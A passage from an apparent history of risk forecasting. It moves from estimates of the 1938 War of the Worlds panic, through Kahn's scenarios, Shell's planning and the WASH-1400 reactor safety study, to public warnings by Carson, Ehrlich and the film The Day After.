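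Estimates of the play's audience differ widely. *Page from the Past* (2016) describes a survey in which interviewers telephoned 5,000 households on the evening of the broadcast and found only about 2%, or roughly 100 homes, tuned to it. Slightly fewer than four million people had heard the Mercury Theatre the week before. Yet in a Gallup poll taken six weeks after the broadcast, following enormous publicity, 12% of respondents, equivalent to almost 12 million Americans, said they had heard *The War of the Worlds*.

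The table applies Cantril's two percentages to each possible audience.

| Assumed audience | Basis | Took it for news (28%) | Frightened or disturbed (70% of those) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Gallup's poll | 3.4 million | 2.4 million |
| 6 million | Cantril's estimate | 1.7 million | 1.2 million |
| 4 million | Roughly the previous week's audience | 1.1 million | 0.8 million |
| 2.6 million | 2% of a population of 130 million | 0.7 million | 0.5 million |

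Even the bottom row gives half a million frightened people, so a small audience does not by itself show that there was no panic. The percentages are a bigger problem, because if six million people heard the play and 12 million said they had, at least half of those who told Gallup they had listened were wrong. Cantril's 28% and 70% are based on that same group's answers. He acknowledged that publicity might have led some people to report a broadcast they had not heard, but he still called his figure for the number frightened a "very minimum" because others would have been too ashamed to admit their fear. The first error would make his figure too high and the second would make it too low, and he had no measurement of either.

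The figures also don't distinguish fear from panic, though a person can be disturbed by a play without acting on it. The media historian W. Joseph Campbell observed in Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth* that Cantril counted people as "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited" without defining the words.

Cantril's interviews can't fill the gap, because all 135 people lived in New Jersey, where the fictional Martians had landed, and the interviewers found them by asking around. Cantril admitted that the sample did not represent the country or the audience. His team also tried to interview people whom the newspapers had described as terrified, but Socolow reports that the effort was almost entirely futile. That failure is good evidence against the newspaper stories, since the researchers had every reason to look hard for frightened people.

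Newspapers had a reason to exaggerate. Socolow and Pooley argued that publishers wanted to show advertisers and regulators that radio was irresponsible. *Editor and Publisher*, the newspaper industry's trade journal, warned that radio had yet to prove itself "competent to perform the news job". This motive makes the coverage less credible, but not every newspaper shared it. The *New York World-Telegram*, for example, used the episode to argue against government censorship of radio. Campbell's objection is stronger because it does not depend on motive. He argued that most reports were anecdotes that wire services had gathered in a hurry and nobody had followed up.

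The Princeton researchers also had something at stake, because their project needed publications to win another Rockefeller grant. The publisher advertised the book as a "mystery-adventure story". Stanton and Lazarsfeld later disparaged Cantril's work to foundation officials, but both had quarrelled with him over the book, so their verdicts are also suspect.

How far the revision should go is less certain. Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, cited research by the historian A. Brad Schwartz and others to argue that the broadcast frightened fewer than 50 Americans enough to make them flee outside. But *The New York Times* reported in 1938 that more than twenty families ran out of their homes in a single block of Newark. If those families averaged three people each, that block alone would exceed 50, so accepting the lower figure means rejecting or heavily discounting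 the report. Historians can also count only the people who left some record. The ratings are uncertain too. Socolow wrote in 2008 that the ratings company C. E. Hooper had not rated the programme because it had no sponsor, but the 1940 account in *Broadcasting* quoted a Hooper rating for it.

Some people were alarmed. The city manager of Trenton complained to the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, that the broadcast had crippled his police department's communications for about three hours. *The New York Times* received 875 telephone calls. Reporters treated jammed switchboards as a sign of panic, but people who called a newspaper to ask whether Martians had landed were checking the story. Some of the callers had only heard about the broadcast secondhand, and others were asking after relatives. Letters to CBS also suggest a calmer audience. Of 1,770 people who wrote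 to its main station, 1,086 praised the play.

### What survives of the findings on checking

Cantril's interviews are poor evidence of how many people panicked but better evidence of how frightened people reasoned. One listener who checked the street, found it deserted and took that as proof of the invasion is enough to show that a check can fail in this way. Only a representative sample could show how often this happened.

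The link with education rests on broader evidence, most of it from Stanton's national survey. It could still be overstated if college graduates were more embarrassed to admit that a play about Martians had fooled them. The same doubt applies to late listening. Missing the beginning was a respectable excuse, and newspapers had already offered it on the public's behalf. That might help to explain why more people gave it in Gallup's poll, six weeks after the broadcast, than in the CBS survey.

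Checking a frightening story against an independent source is good advice however many people believed the broadcast, because independent confirmation makes a story more likely to be true.

Pooley and Socolow point out that Cantril's book mainly explained why people who heard the same programme reacted so differently. Scholars often remember it as proof of nearly the opposite, that the media can inject beliefs into a passive public. Lazarsfeld did not find the panic itself very interesting, so he pressed Cantril to concentrate on how listeners checked whether the broadcast was true.

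A claim that a story caused panic therefore needs the same scrutiny as the story. Checking it requires establishing how many people encountered the story, how many believed it and what they did as a result, using sources that did not copy one another. Disproving one panic does not disprove the rest. Nardi, in *Halloween Horrors and Common Sense*, writes that a Spanish version of the play caused a similar panic in Ecuador eleven years later, a claim that needs to be checked against evidence from Ecuador. The American legend has persisted despite its critics. When Krugman compared the Citrini memo with the broadcast in 2026, he wrote that thousands of Americans had panicked in 1938, "packing churches, fleeing their homes, and jamming switchboards".

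## 1950 to 1981: scenario writing and quantitative risk analysis become separate methods

No war between two nuclear powers had happened by the 1950s, so nobody could check claims about one the way a listener in 1938 could check the Martian bulletins against another station. Military analysts responded by writing imaginary wars. Engineers assessing the danger of nuclear reactors also had almost no accidents to study, so they broke an imagined accident into small failures and estimated a probability for each. By 1981 scenario writing and quantitative risk analysis were separate methods, with different experts and different rules about numbers.

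### Kahn's imagined wars

SRI's *Scenario planning* notes that many people credit Herman Kahn, who analysed nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s, with the method. Kahn became famous with *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in which he argued that the United States had to be able to strike back after a nuclear attack. He also imagined a Doomsday Machine, a weapon so destructive that a country could set it off on its own territory. According to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, he was one model for the title character of the film *Dr. Strangelove*. By 1962 he had left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, another research organisation.

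Many readers found Kahn's calm about mass death repellent. Kahn (1962) replied in *In Defense of Thinking* that refusing to think about nuclear war would not prevent one. He compared this refusal to the silence of respectable people in Victorian England about brothel-keepers who held thousands of girls by force. Partly because of that silence, he argued, the trade lasted years longer there than on the Continent.

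Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined a scenario as an attempt to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. If the situation is a nuclear exchange that began with a quarrel over Berlin, the analyst works out steps that might lead there, marks the points where somebody's decision could have changed the course of events, and follows some of the other branches. Kahn thought this made analysts face details they could avoid in an abstract discussion, such as how one leader's personality might affect a military crisis. He also thought invented cases could make up "to some degree" for the shortage of real ones.

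Invented wars provide only limited evidence about real ones, because analysts choose how they end and historians of real wars can't. Invented wars record what analysts believe about war, which may be worth knowing, but a hundred of them would not show how often a crisis over Berlin leads to a nuclear exchange.

Some critics complained that only a paranoid person could think up such plots. Kahn answered that planners are responsible for what can go wrong. Others worried that scenarios might be unrealistic enough to mislead people. Kahn replied that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device" and that critics could not be sure what an unknown future would rule out. The Spectator had defended Chesney's secret torpedoes in much the same way in 1871. Both defences are flawed because they could be used to defend any story.

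His advice on plausibility was more careful. He thought writers should aim for it but not limit themselves to it, because many real events would have seemed implausible beforehand. He wrote that "a man who knew no history might not believe any" of its sequences of events. He also admitted that scenarios may not help with possibilities they don't focus on.

### Shell's contrasting futures

Pierre Wack, an economist at the French branch of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, adapted Kahn's method for business. Since 1965 Shell had relied on a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that such forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. They fail when conditions change, which is when a company most needs them.

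In 1970 Wack tried combining two uncertainties about the French market. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and France might keep or relax the rules that favoured its national oil companies. This gave four possible futures, but Wack found them little help because the obvious strategies for them contradicted one another and managers had no basis for choosing.

He made more progress by separating what was uncertain from what past events had already settled. A planner who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, for example, can predict the flood downstream. He wrote that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, at Allahabad three or four days later and at Benares two days after that.

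Wack's group asked how much oil each exporting country had and how much money it could usefully spend, and concluded that no country had both ample oil and ample use for the money. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but would soon earn more than its government could use, so it would gain by leaving oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would start to shrink, so it would want higher prices more than higher output. Meanwhile, the importing countries wanted more oil every year. Bloch had been unable to measure how governments decide to go to war. Wack's group had an easier problem because it could infer what governments wanted from figures it already had.

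In September 1972 the group showed Shell's top managers two families of stories. In the first, the oil supply broke down around 1975, when the exporters were due to renegotiate prices. The second assumed there would somehow be enough oil. One story in it, which the planners called "three miracles", required explorers to find enough oil in every region at once, exporters to pump it whenever customers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt supplies. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough. If just three regions had to succeed, and their chances were independent, the probability would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, before counting the other two miracles. Wack used the conjunction rule to discredit a comfortable story by making managers see how much had to go right for it to come true.

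Shell's planners considered some scenarios more likely than others, although they did not give each one a numerical probability. In 1972 Wack called the breakdown of supply the most likely outcome. By 1973 he thought it was certain and that only its date and size were open. His group then wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the breakdown came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

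In October 1973, Arab exporters cut off oil to some importing countries, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. In a history of its own scenarios, Shell (2013) claimed that its decision makers were mentally prepared "because they had already imagined it." But Wack wrote that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had really acted on the 1972 scenarios.

The 1973 crisis is also weak evidence for the method. Wack's group predicted the direction of events correctly but dated them about two years too late. It got the direction right by analysing reserves and motives, and it could have published that analysis as an ordinary forecast. According to a 2013 article in Harvard Business Review, Shell's kind of planning "has never really been about predicting the future". If so, a correct prediction can't prove that it works. Wack came to think that the purpose of the stories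 was to change how managers pictured the world. That may be true, but his evidence was his own experience at one company.

### Four stories from a grid

The two-by-two grid that disappointed Wack in 1970 later became the standard way to write scenarios in many fields, a method planners call Intuitive Logics. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues describe it in eight stages in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025). Suppose an electricity company is using the method in 1975.

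1. The planners choose a focal issue, such as whether to build nuclear power stations over the next twenty years.
2. They list the driving forces that could affect it, such as economic growth, fuel prices, protests and safety rules.
3. They group the forces into clusters and draw arrows from causes to effects, until each cluster ends in one outcome. Growth and fuel prices might lead to "demand for electricity", and protests and safety rules to "public acceptance of reactors".
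4. They give each outcome two values, "the two most extreme, yet still plausible". Demand might triple or stay flat.
5. They rank the clusters by how uncertain the outcomes are and how much they would affect the focal issue, and keep the top two.
6. They cross these two to make a grid with four boxes.
7. They note what the world in each box would be like.
8. They write a narrative for each box that explains how that world came about.

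The company might end up with a grid like this:

| | The public accepts reactors | The public rejects reactors |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand triples** | The company builds reactors as fast as it can. | It burns more coal, and there are power cuts. |
| **Demand stays flat** | It has built too many reactors and loses money. | It abandons half-built reactors. |

Four stories are better than one because a manager who reads all four can't easily mistake any of them for the future. But the planners don't assign probabilities to the boxes, which aren't necessarily equally likely, so a company can't use the grid to estimate how likely a reactor is to melt down. The planners also lose most of the possibilities at stage five. Ten uncertainties with two outcomes each can combine in 1,024 ways, and the grid distinguishes only four.

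### Event trees and fault trees

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published a study of how bad a reactor accident could be, but it had no good estimate of how likely one was. In 1972 it asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study of both. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes the private doubts of Stephen Hanauer, an AEC official: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study took about sixty people three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, published the results in October 1975 as report WASH-1400.

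NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) relied on two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows it forward. Suppose that a pipe carrying a reactor's cooling water breaks with a probability of 0.01 a year, or about once a century. An emergency cooling system should take over, but it fails one time in ten. A backup system, which could also cool the reactor alone, fails one time in twenty. The tree then has four branches:

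| Emergency system | Backup system | Calculation | Probability a year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.95 | 0.00855 | The plant closes for repairs. |
| Works | Fails | 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.05 | 0.00045 | The plant closes for longer repairs. |
| Fails | Works | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.00095 | The plant narrowly escapes a meltdown. |
| Fails | Fails | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.00005 | The reactor core melts. |

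The four probabilities add up to 0.01, because every break ends in one of these ways. The last is 0.00005 a year, or one in 20,000. By coincidence, Rasmussen's team reached the same figure for a core melt in a real reactor, after examining thousands of possible paths.

A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes. Engineers use it when a system has failed too rarely for them to estimate its failure rate directly, but there are failure records for its parts. Suppose that the backup system fails if its power supply fails, which has a probability of 0.01, or if both of its pumps fail. If each pump fails independently with a probability of 0.2, both fail with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The system then fails with a probability of just under 0.05, the number in the table.

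A novelist would write only the last row, in which the pipe breaks at four in the morning, the emergency system doesn't start, the backup fails too, and the core melts. Every step would be believable, but the reader would not learn that such a break happens about once a century, or that 199 out of 200 breaks end without a meltdown. Nor could the reader work out that halving the failure rate of either cooling system would halve the chance of disaster. *The Battle of Dorking* also described only the sequence in which all the safeguards failed.

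### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, turned this kind of table into a general definition. Both were engineering consultants. They argued that anyone who analyses a risk has to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for each possibility form a triplet, and the risk is the whole set:

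R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage it would do. Kaplan and Garrick used "scenario" more loosely than Kahn did. Their scenarios did not need a plot, and one could be a whole category of events, such as "pipe break".

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. A one-in-ten chance of killing one person and a one-in-100,000 chance of killing 10,000 people both come to 0.1 expected deaths, but few governments would treat them alike. They preferred to show the probability of damage at or above each level, as Rasmussen's team had done. The team estimated that, each year, a single reactor had a one-in-3-million chance of an accident that killed ten or more people and a one-in-100-million chance of one that killed a thousand or more.

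Rasmussen's critics had objected that no list of accidents is ever complete, and they worried about the ones he had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list could not be complete, but pointed out that a list for coal or any other alternative would be incomplete too, so the objection doesn't show that a country should avoid reactors. They proposed adding a row called "other" for everything nobody had thought of. They argued that its probability could be estimated like any other, starting from the evidence that nothing in that row had happened yet.

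That evidence is weak when the experience is short. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors in the United States had run for a combined 300 years or so without a core melt. If unforeseen causes melted a core once in every 100 reactor-years, the chance of no melts in 300 years would still be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record was therefore strong evidence only against rates above one in 100, which is 200 times the rate that Rasmussen's team had estimated, and any confidence that the rate was lower had to come from the engineering analysis.

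### The dispute over WASH-1400

Most people who read about the study read only its executive summary. The summary stated that, with 100 reactors running, the chance of an accident killing a thousand people was one in a million a year, the same as for a meteorite. This comparison counted only people who died soon after the accident. Elsewhere, the summary estimated that a severe accident would cause about 170 later cancers a year. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the regulator's own account, acknowledges that the team presented its very low probabilities more confidently than its limited data justified.

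In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included both critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the tree method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply it well enough to be confident that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience. The group was much more critical of the results. It could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study's team had understated the uncertainty. The team had said that its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, which the group thought was too small, though it could not say what the right number was.

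Its most striking example concerned control rods, which operators insert into a reactor to stop the chain reaction. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, three neighbouring rods will all fail one time in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all of them, the figure is one in a million (10⁻⁶). Rasmussen's team did not know which was closer to the truth, so it multiplied the two figures and took the square root:

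√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

This gives one in a billion. An ordinary average of the same two figures gives about one in two million, which is 500 times higher, and the team had no good engineering reason to prefer either average. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind."

A shared cause would also change the result of the event tree above. The 0.05 in its last row has to be the chance that the backup fails *when the emergency system has already failed*. If whatever disabled the emergency system, such as a fire, would also disable the backup half the time, the diagram stays the same but the probability of a meltdown becomes 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.0005 a year, which is ten times higher.

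Rasmussen's team had judged that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added very little to the total risk. Lewis and colleagues doubted this. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to check for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling, and the operators improvised another way to keep the reactor cool. Fire was therefore a more serious cause than the team had estimated. However, the team had also been unable to quantify the operators' ability to improvise, which made its estimates too pessimistic. The reviewers could not tell which kind of error was larger.

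In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that outside experts had not reviewed the study adequately. Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Using the trees, Rasmussen's team had correctly listed small leaks and human error among the important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting this finding.

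The accident suggested that the overall estimate was too low, but a single accident can't show by how much. Lewis and colleagues had cited 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. If the chance of a core melt is one in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one in that time is about 3%. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded instead that the study's results were probably too high by a factor of 12. The company had helped to produce the original study, which is a reason for caution. But the company also judged that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so it agreed with Lewis and colleagues that the results were much less certain than they looked.

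Derbyshire and colleagues describe the general problem as one of how strong the knowledge behind a number is. An estimate of 1% looks the same whether it comes from 10,000 recorded tests of a valve or from two engineers' guesses. They note that under newer guidance on risk assessment, analysts should report the strength of their evidence alongside each probability. Lewis and colleagues had made a similar recommendation in 1978, that analysts should give an upper and a lower bound instead of a single figure where data are scarce.

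### Whether "plausible" widens thinking

Supporters of Intuitive Logics respond to the weakness of numerical estimates by asking what is plausible instead of what is probable. They argue that probabilities come from past experience, so planners who rely on them will imagine a future much like the past. Asking what is plausible should lead planners to consider a wider range. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whole scenario exercises, but Derbyshire and colleagues isolated the fourth stage of the method, in which planners choose two extreme values.

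The researchers recruited 264 native English speakers with university degrees through a website and gave each a short lesson in scenario planning. The participants then saw diagrams of the forces affecting deaths from COVID-19 in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, along with the August 2021 figures (2,989 deaths in the month and a median price of £264,244). The researchers asked everyone for a high and a low value some months ahead, but asked one group for "probable" values, another for "plausible" ones and the third for "surprising" ones.

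For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was roughly £76,000 in the "probable" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £193,000 in the "surprising" group. The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was only just statistically significant for house prices and was not significant for COVID-19 deaths. "Surprising" produced a significantly wider range than either of the other words on both topics.

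The result for deaths is less reliable than the one for house prices. Half the participants saw a simple diagram and half saw a more complicated one. Among those who saw the complicated diagram, the average range was slightly narrower for "surprising" (10,120 deaths) than for "plausible" (10,739). The overall difference seems to have come largely from a few very large guesses by people who saw the simple diagram.

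The experiment is good evidence that the word "plausible" is not enough to make people think beyond what they consider probable. It does not show that the two words mean the same thing. When asked what "plausible" meant, the group given that word distinguished a compelling, coherent story from an event that was likely to happen, so people could apparently tell the ideas apart and still give similar numbers. The participants also worked alone for about twenty minutes, whereas a real exercise can bring experts together for several days. Arguing with colleagues might widen their thinking even if the word does not, but supporters would need separate evidence for that.

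Derbyshire and colleagues recommend replacing "plausible" with "surprising", which is an easy change, but a wider range is not necessarily a better one. Asking people for a surprising number is close to asking them for a more extreme one. Someone can widen the range by answering that the median house will cost a million pounds within a year, without knowing anything more about house prices. The researchers measured how far apart the answers were, not whether the real figure later fell between them.

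## 1962 to 2000: public warnings of poisoning, famine, nuclear war and machines

Kahn and Rasmussen wrote mostly for officials and engineers. Over the same decades, other authors warned the general public of catastrophe, although the public lacked the expertise to analyse the risks and the authority to act on them. Four of these warnings concerned pesticides, population, nuclear war and self-copying machines, and the evidence for them varied widely.

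### Carson's imaginary town

Rachel Carson (1962) warned in *Silent Spring* that Americans were poisoning their surroundings with DDT and other pesticides. She was a marine biologist who had edited the US Fish and Wildlife Service's publications and written best-sellers about the sea. Her first chapter, "A Fable for Tomorrow", which TeachRock's *Handout 1* reprints, is a short story about a pretty farming town where the cattle and sheep begin to die, hens hatch no chicks, and children fall ill at play and die within hours. Spring comes without birdsong. A white powder had fallen on the roofs and lawns some weeks earlier, and Carson writes that the people "had done it themselves."

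The story has no dates, no enemy and no hero. In the same chapter, Carson wrote that the town did not exist and that she knew of no community that had suffered all these misfortunes, but that "every one of these disasters has actually happened somewhere". Those past cases are good evidence that each disaster could happen, but weaker evidence that all of them would happen in one place. However, the misfortunes had a common cause, so a town that sprayed heavily enough to lose its birds might well lose its bees and fish too.

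Carson's argument did not depend on the fable, because the rest of the book deals with real cases. Her list of sources, arranged by chapter and page, fills more than fifty pages of the 2002 edition. In an introduction to that edition, the historian Linda Lear reports that the chemical industry spent a quarter of a million dollars to discredit her. According to Lear, the worst her critics could say was that she had told one side of the story and relied on case studies that nobody could verify. The first charge was partly fair, since DDT had also helped to control insects that spread disease. The chemical company Monsanto published a rival story, "The Desolate Year", in which insects overrun an America without pesticides. Like the replies to Chesney in 1871, it was fiction and did little to refute the warning it answered.

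Measurements later settled part of the dispute. In 1967 the British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe compared birds' eggs from different decades and found that peregrine falcon eggshells had become thinner after the mid-1940s, when DDT came into use. Other researchers traced the thinning to a breakdown product of DDT. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and the shells of several species thickened again. Carson's warning about human cancer is less settled, and Lear describes a debate that was still bitter forty years later.

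Garrard writes in *Beginnings* that modern environmentalism is generally agreed to start with "A Fable for Tomorrow", which opens Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962). In Lear's plausible account, the book caught President Kennedy's attention, federal and state investigations followed, and communities organised against aerial spraying. But she also calls the failure to reduce pesticide use one of the major policy failures of the period.

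### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford University biologist known to his colleagues for his work on butterflies, wrote in *The Population Bomb* that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" (Ehrlich, 1968). Ehrlich began by calculating how fast populations double. If a country has 30 births and 10 deaths a year for every thousand people, its population grows by 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years. Its food supply must also double in that time just to keep the amount of food per person at the same inadequate level.

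Ehrlich drew two testable claims from this. He predicted that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve to death each year in the 1970s, and that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate".

Ehrlich also wrote three scenarios. Paleo-Future's *The Population Bomb* (2007), a hostile blog post, quotes the first at length. In it, China suffers floods and famine in 1972 and sends troops into a war in Thailand in January 1973. After American nuclear strikes, five Chinese bombs explode in the sea off California and the neighbouring states, and the fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. According to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*, Ehrlich offered such stories as "possibilities, not predictions". He wrote that none of the scenarios would come true as stated, "but they describe the kinds of disasters that will occur".

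Ehrlich was more careful elsewhere. American Vision, a conservative Christian group that opposes him, quotes a passage from the first edition in which he called the future food supply "open to debate". He wrote that the optimists might be right, but that most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and people should plan accordingly. This argument for insurance, like Chesney's, would have been much easier to defend than the claims on the book's first page.

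Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed millions of people in the 1970s, but nowhere near ten million a year. A defender could get closer to Ehrlich's number by including children who died of infections because hunger had weakened them. The prediction about the death rate is harder to defend, because the world's death rate fell. Ehrlich's revised edition of 1971 extended the predicted famines from the 1970s to "the 1970s and 1980s". In January 1979 he told CBS, in a clip included in Retro Report's documentary, that "the end" would come within fifteen years, meaning that the planet would no longer be able to support humanity.

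Ehrlich's population arithmetic held up fairly well, but he was wrong about food. The world's population took 43 years to double, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers had planted new varieties. The increase can't be credited to Ehrlich's warning, because plant breeders had started the work in the 1940s and Indian farmers were already growing the new varieties when his book came out in May 1968.

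The book sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than twenty times, according to The Conversation. He had called for population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". In 1977 NBC reported that India had carried out more than eight million sterilisations, many of them by force. Air & Space Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* claims that Ehrlich's predictions "triggered a wave of repression around the world". That overstates his influence in India, which had run a family planning programme since 1952 and whose government had suspended civil liberties in 1975. But Ehrlich did argue for coercion there, and *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) points out that he wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments for a compulsory sterilisation campaign. Demsas was objecting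 to a leading scientific journal's tribute, which called Ehrlich a visionary after his death.

A forecast that may be wrong can justify precautions only if their burden is reasonable. Chesney had asked for a second arsenal, but some of Ehrlich's remedies would have done serious harm even if his forecast had been right.

### *The Day After* and its audience

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film about people in Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence before and after a nuclear attack. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million people watched. The producers had turned down help from the Defense Department because it wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, they described the damage from a war but not its probability.

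Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, an agreement by both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, hoped the film would win people over, and conservatives feared it would. The Reagan Library (2022) has released a memo whose author wanted to publish an article to discourage defence advocates from complaining about the film's technical quality, because its impact would make such complaints look like "mere quibbling". Psychiatrists predicted distress, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency took on extra staff. "We anticipated a panic," admitted one operator of the telephone hotlines for upset viewers, but the hotlines received few calls.

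Researchers were better prepared than in 1938, when Stanton had to write his questionnaire during the broadcast. Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, reported a national telephone survey that reached 510 people on the evening of the broadcast, before the film began, and 418 after it. Support for a mutual freeze did not change, nor did opposition to unilateral disarmament or beliefs about how likely or how terrible a nuclear war would be. The only significant shift helped President Reagan. The share of people who declined to say whether he or his Democratic rival Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, the journal version of the study, described this as a rally-round-the-flag effect and found no sign of a new antinuclear crusade.

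With samples of that size, chance alone can move a percentage by about six points in either direction, so the eleven-point shift is probably real. But the survey could have missed a smaller shift, even one involving six per cent of the audience, or six million people. Support also had limited room to grow, because Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than fifty studies and put support for a mutual freeze at 77%.

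Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave 370 students a questionnaire eight days before the film was broadcast and again ten days after it, without telling them why. Only those who had seen the film became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects, but their attitudes to arms control stayed the same. Nelson and Slem's explanation is that these attitudes also depend on beliefs the film did not address, such as what the Soviet Union wanted. Someone horrified by the prospect of nuclear war can still conclude that America needs more missiles to deter it.

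*War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) measured how long the fear caused by *The Day After* lasted in 37 viewers, recruited mainly through notices at a church and a medical school. On a standard anxiety scale that runs from 20 to 80, their average rose from 40.9 just before the film to 54.7 just after it. Nineteen people returned a further questionnaire three days later, and their average had gone back to its starting level. The other 18 did not reply, so nobody knows whether they had recovered too. How much a film frightens people is a poor guide to the size of the danger. In an earlier experiment, a film about accidents in a woodworking shop had raised men's anxiety by 14 points on the same scale, compared with 11 for the men who watched *The Day After*.

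*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reported broader effects from a survey of the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People came to think they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, wanted less to survive one, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. But they also became more likely to say they would do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched. Many of the other changes also appeared in people who had not watched, and Schofield and Pavelchak thought the publicity had affected them. But the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, as new American missiles reached West Germany, and that could also have made people more pessimistic. Adams avoided this problem by finishing his interviews on the evening of the broadcast, but he could not detect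 changes that took days to develop.

For *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, Miller and Quarles (1984) interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film was broadcast and 232 after it. Watching the film made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern, but they rated nuclear war no more important than before relative to inflation, unemployment or crime.

The best-known story about the film's influence is about Reagan, who watched a tape at Camp David in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed." Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to sharply reverse his rhetoric and policy. Gizmodo argues instead that Reagan thought the film vindicated his tough policy towards the Soviet Union. The diary supports both views, since he also resolved to do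 everything possible to maintain a deterrent.

Reagan became more conciliatory in 1984, but the film may not have been the reason. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, and in November it had come close to mistaking a NATO exercise for an attack. Reagan had also said in a radio address in April 1982, before he saw the film, that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy. The missiles went to Europe on schedule, and Reagan wanted faster research into missile defence. The diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but it can't show whether he would have acted differently if he had not seen it.

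### When fear leads to action

The extended parallel process model, proposed by the communication researcher Kim Witte in 1992, might explain why so much fear produced so little change. In this model, people who encounter a fear appeal first judge how bad the threat is and whether it is likely to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If they answer yes to both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the message as manipulation.

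A viewer in Kansas could not stop a missile the way a smoker can stop smoking. Fiske found that most people did nothing about nuclear war beyond telling pollsters they supported a freeze, and found no evidence that they expected their actions to make a difference.

Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, had already tested a similar prediction, that the film would reduce people's intention to act because it frightened them without offering a remedy. Steyaert gave questionnaires to 63 students before and after they watched the film, and to 316 who did not watch it. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, an odd result that most other studies of the film did not reproduce. Schofield and Pavelchak's findings only partly fit Witte's model. Their respondents felt less able to help, as the model would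 suggest, but were more willing to try.

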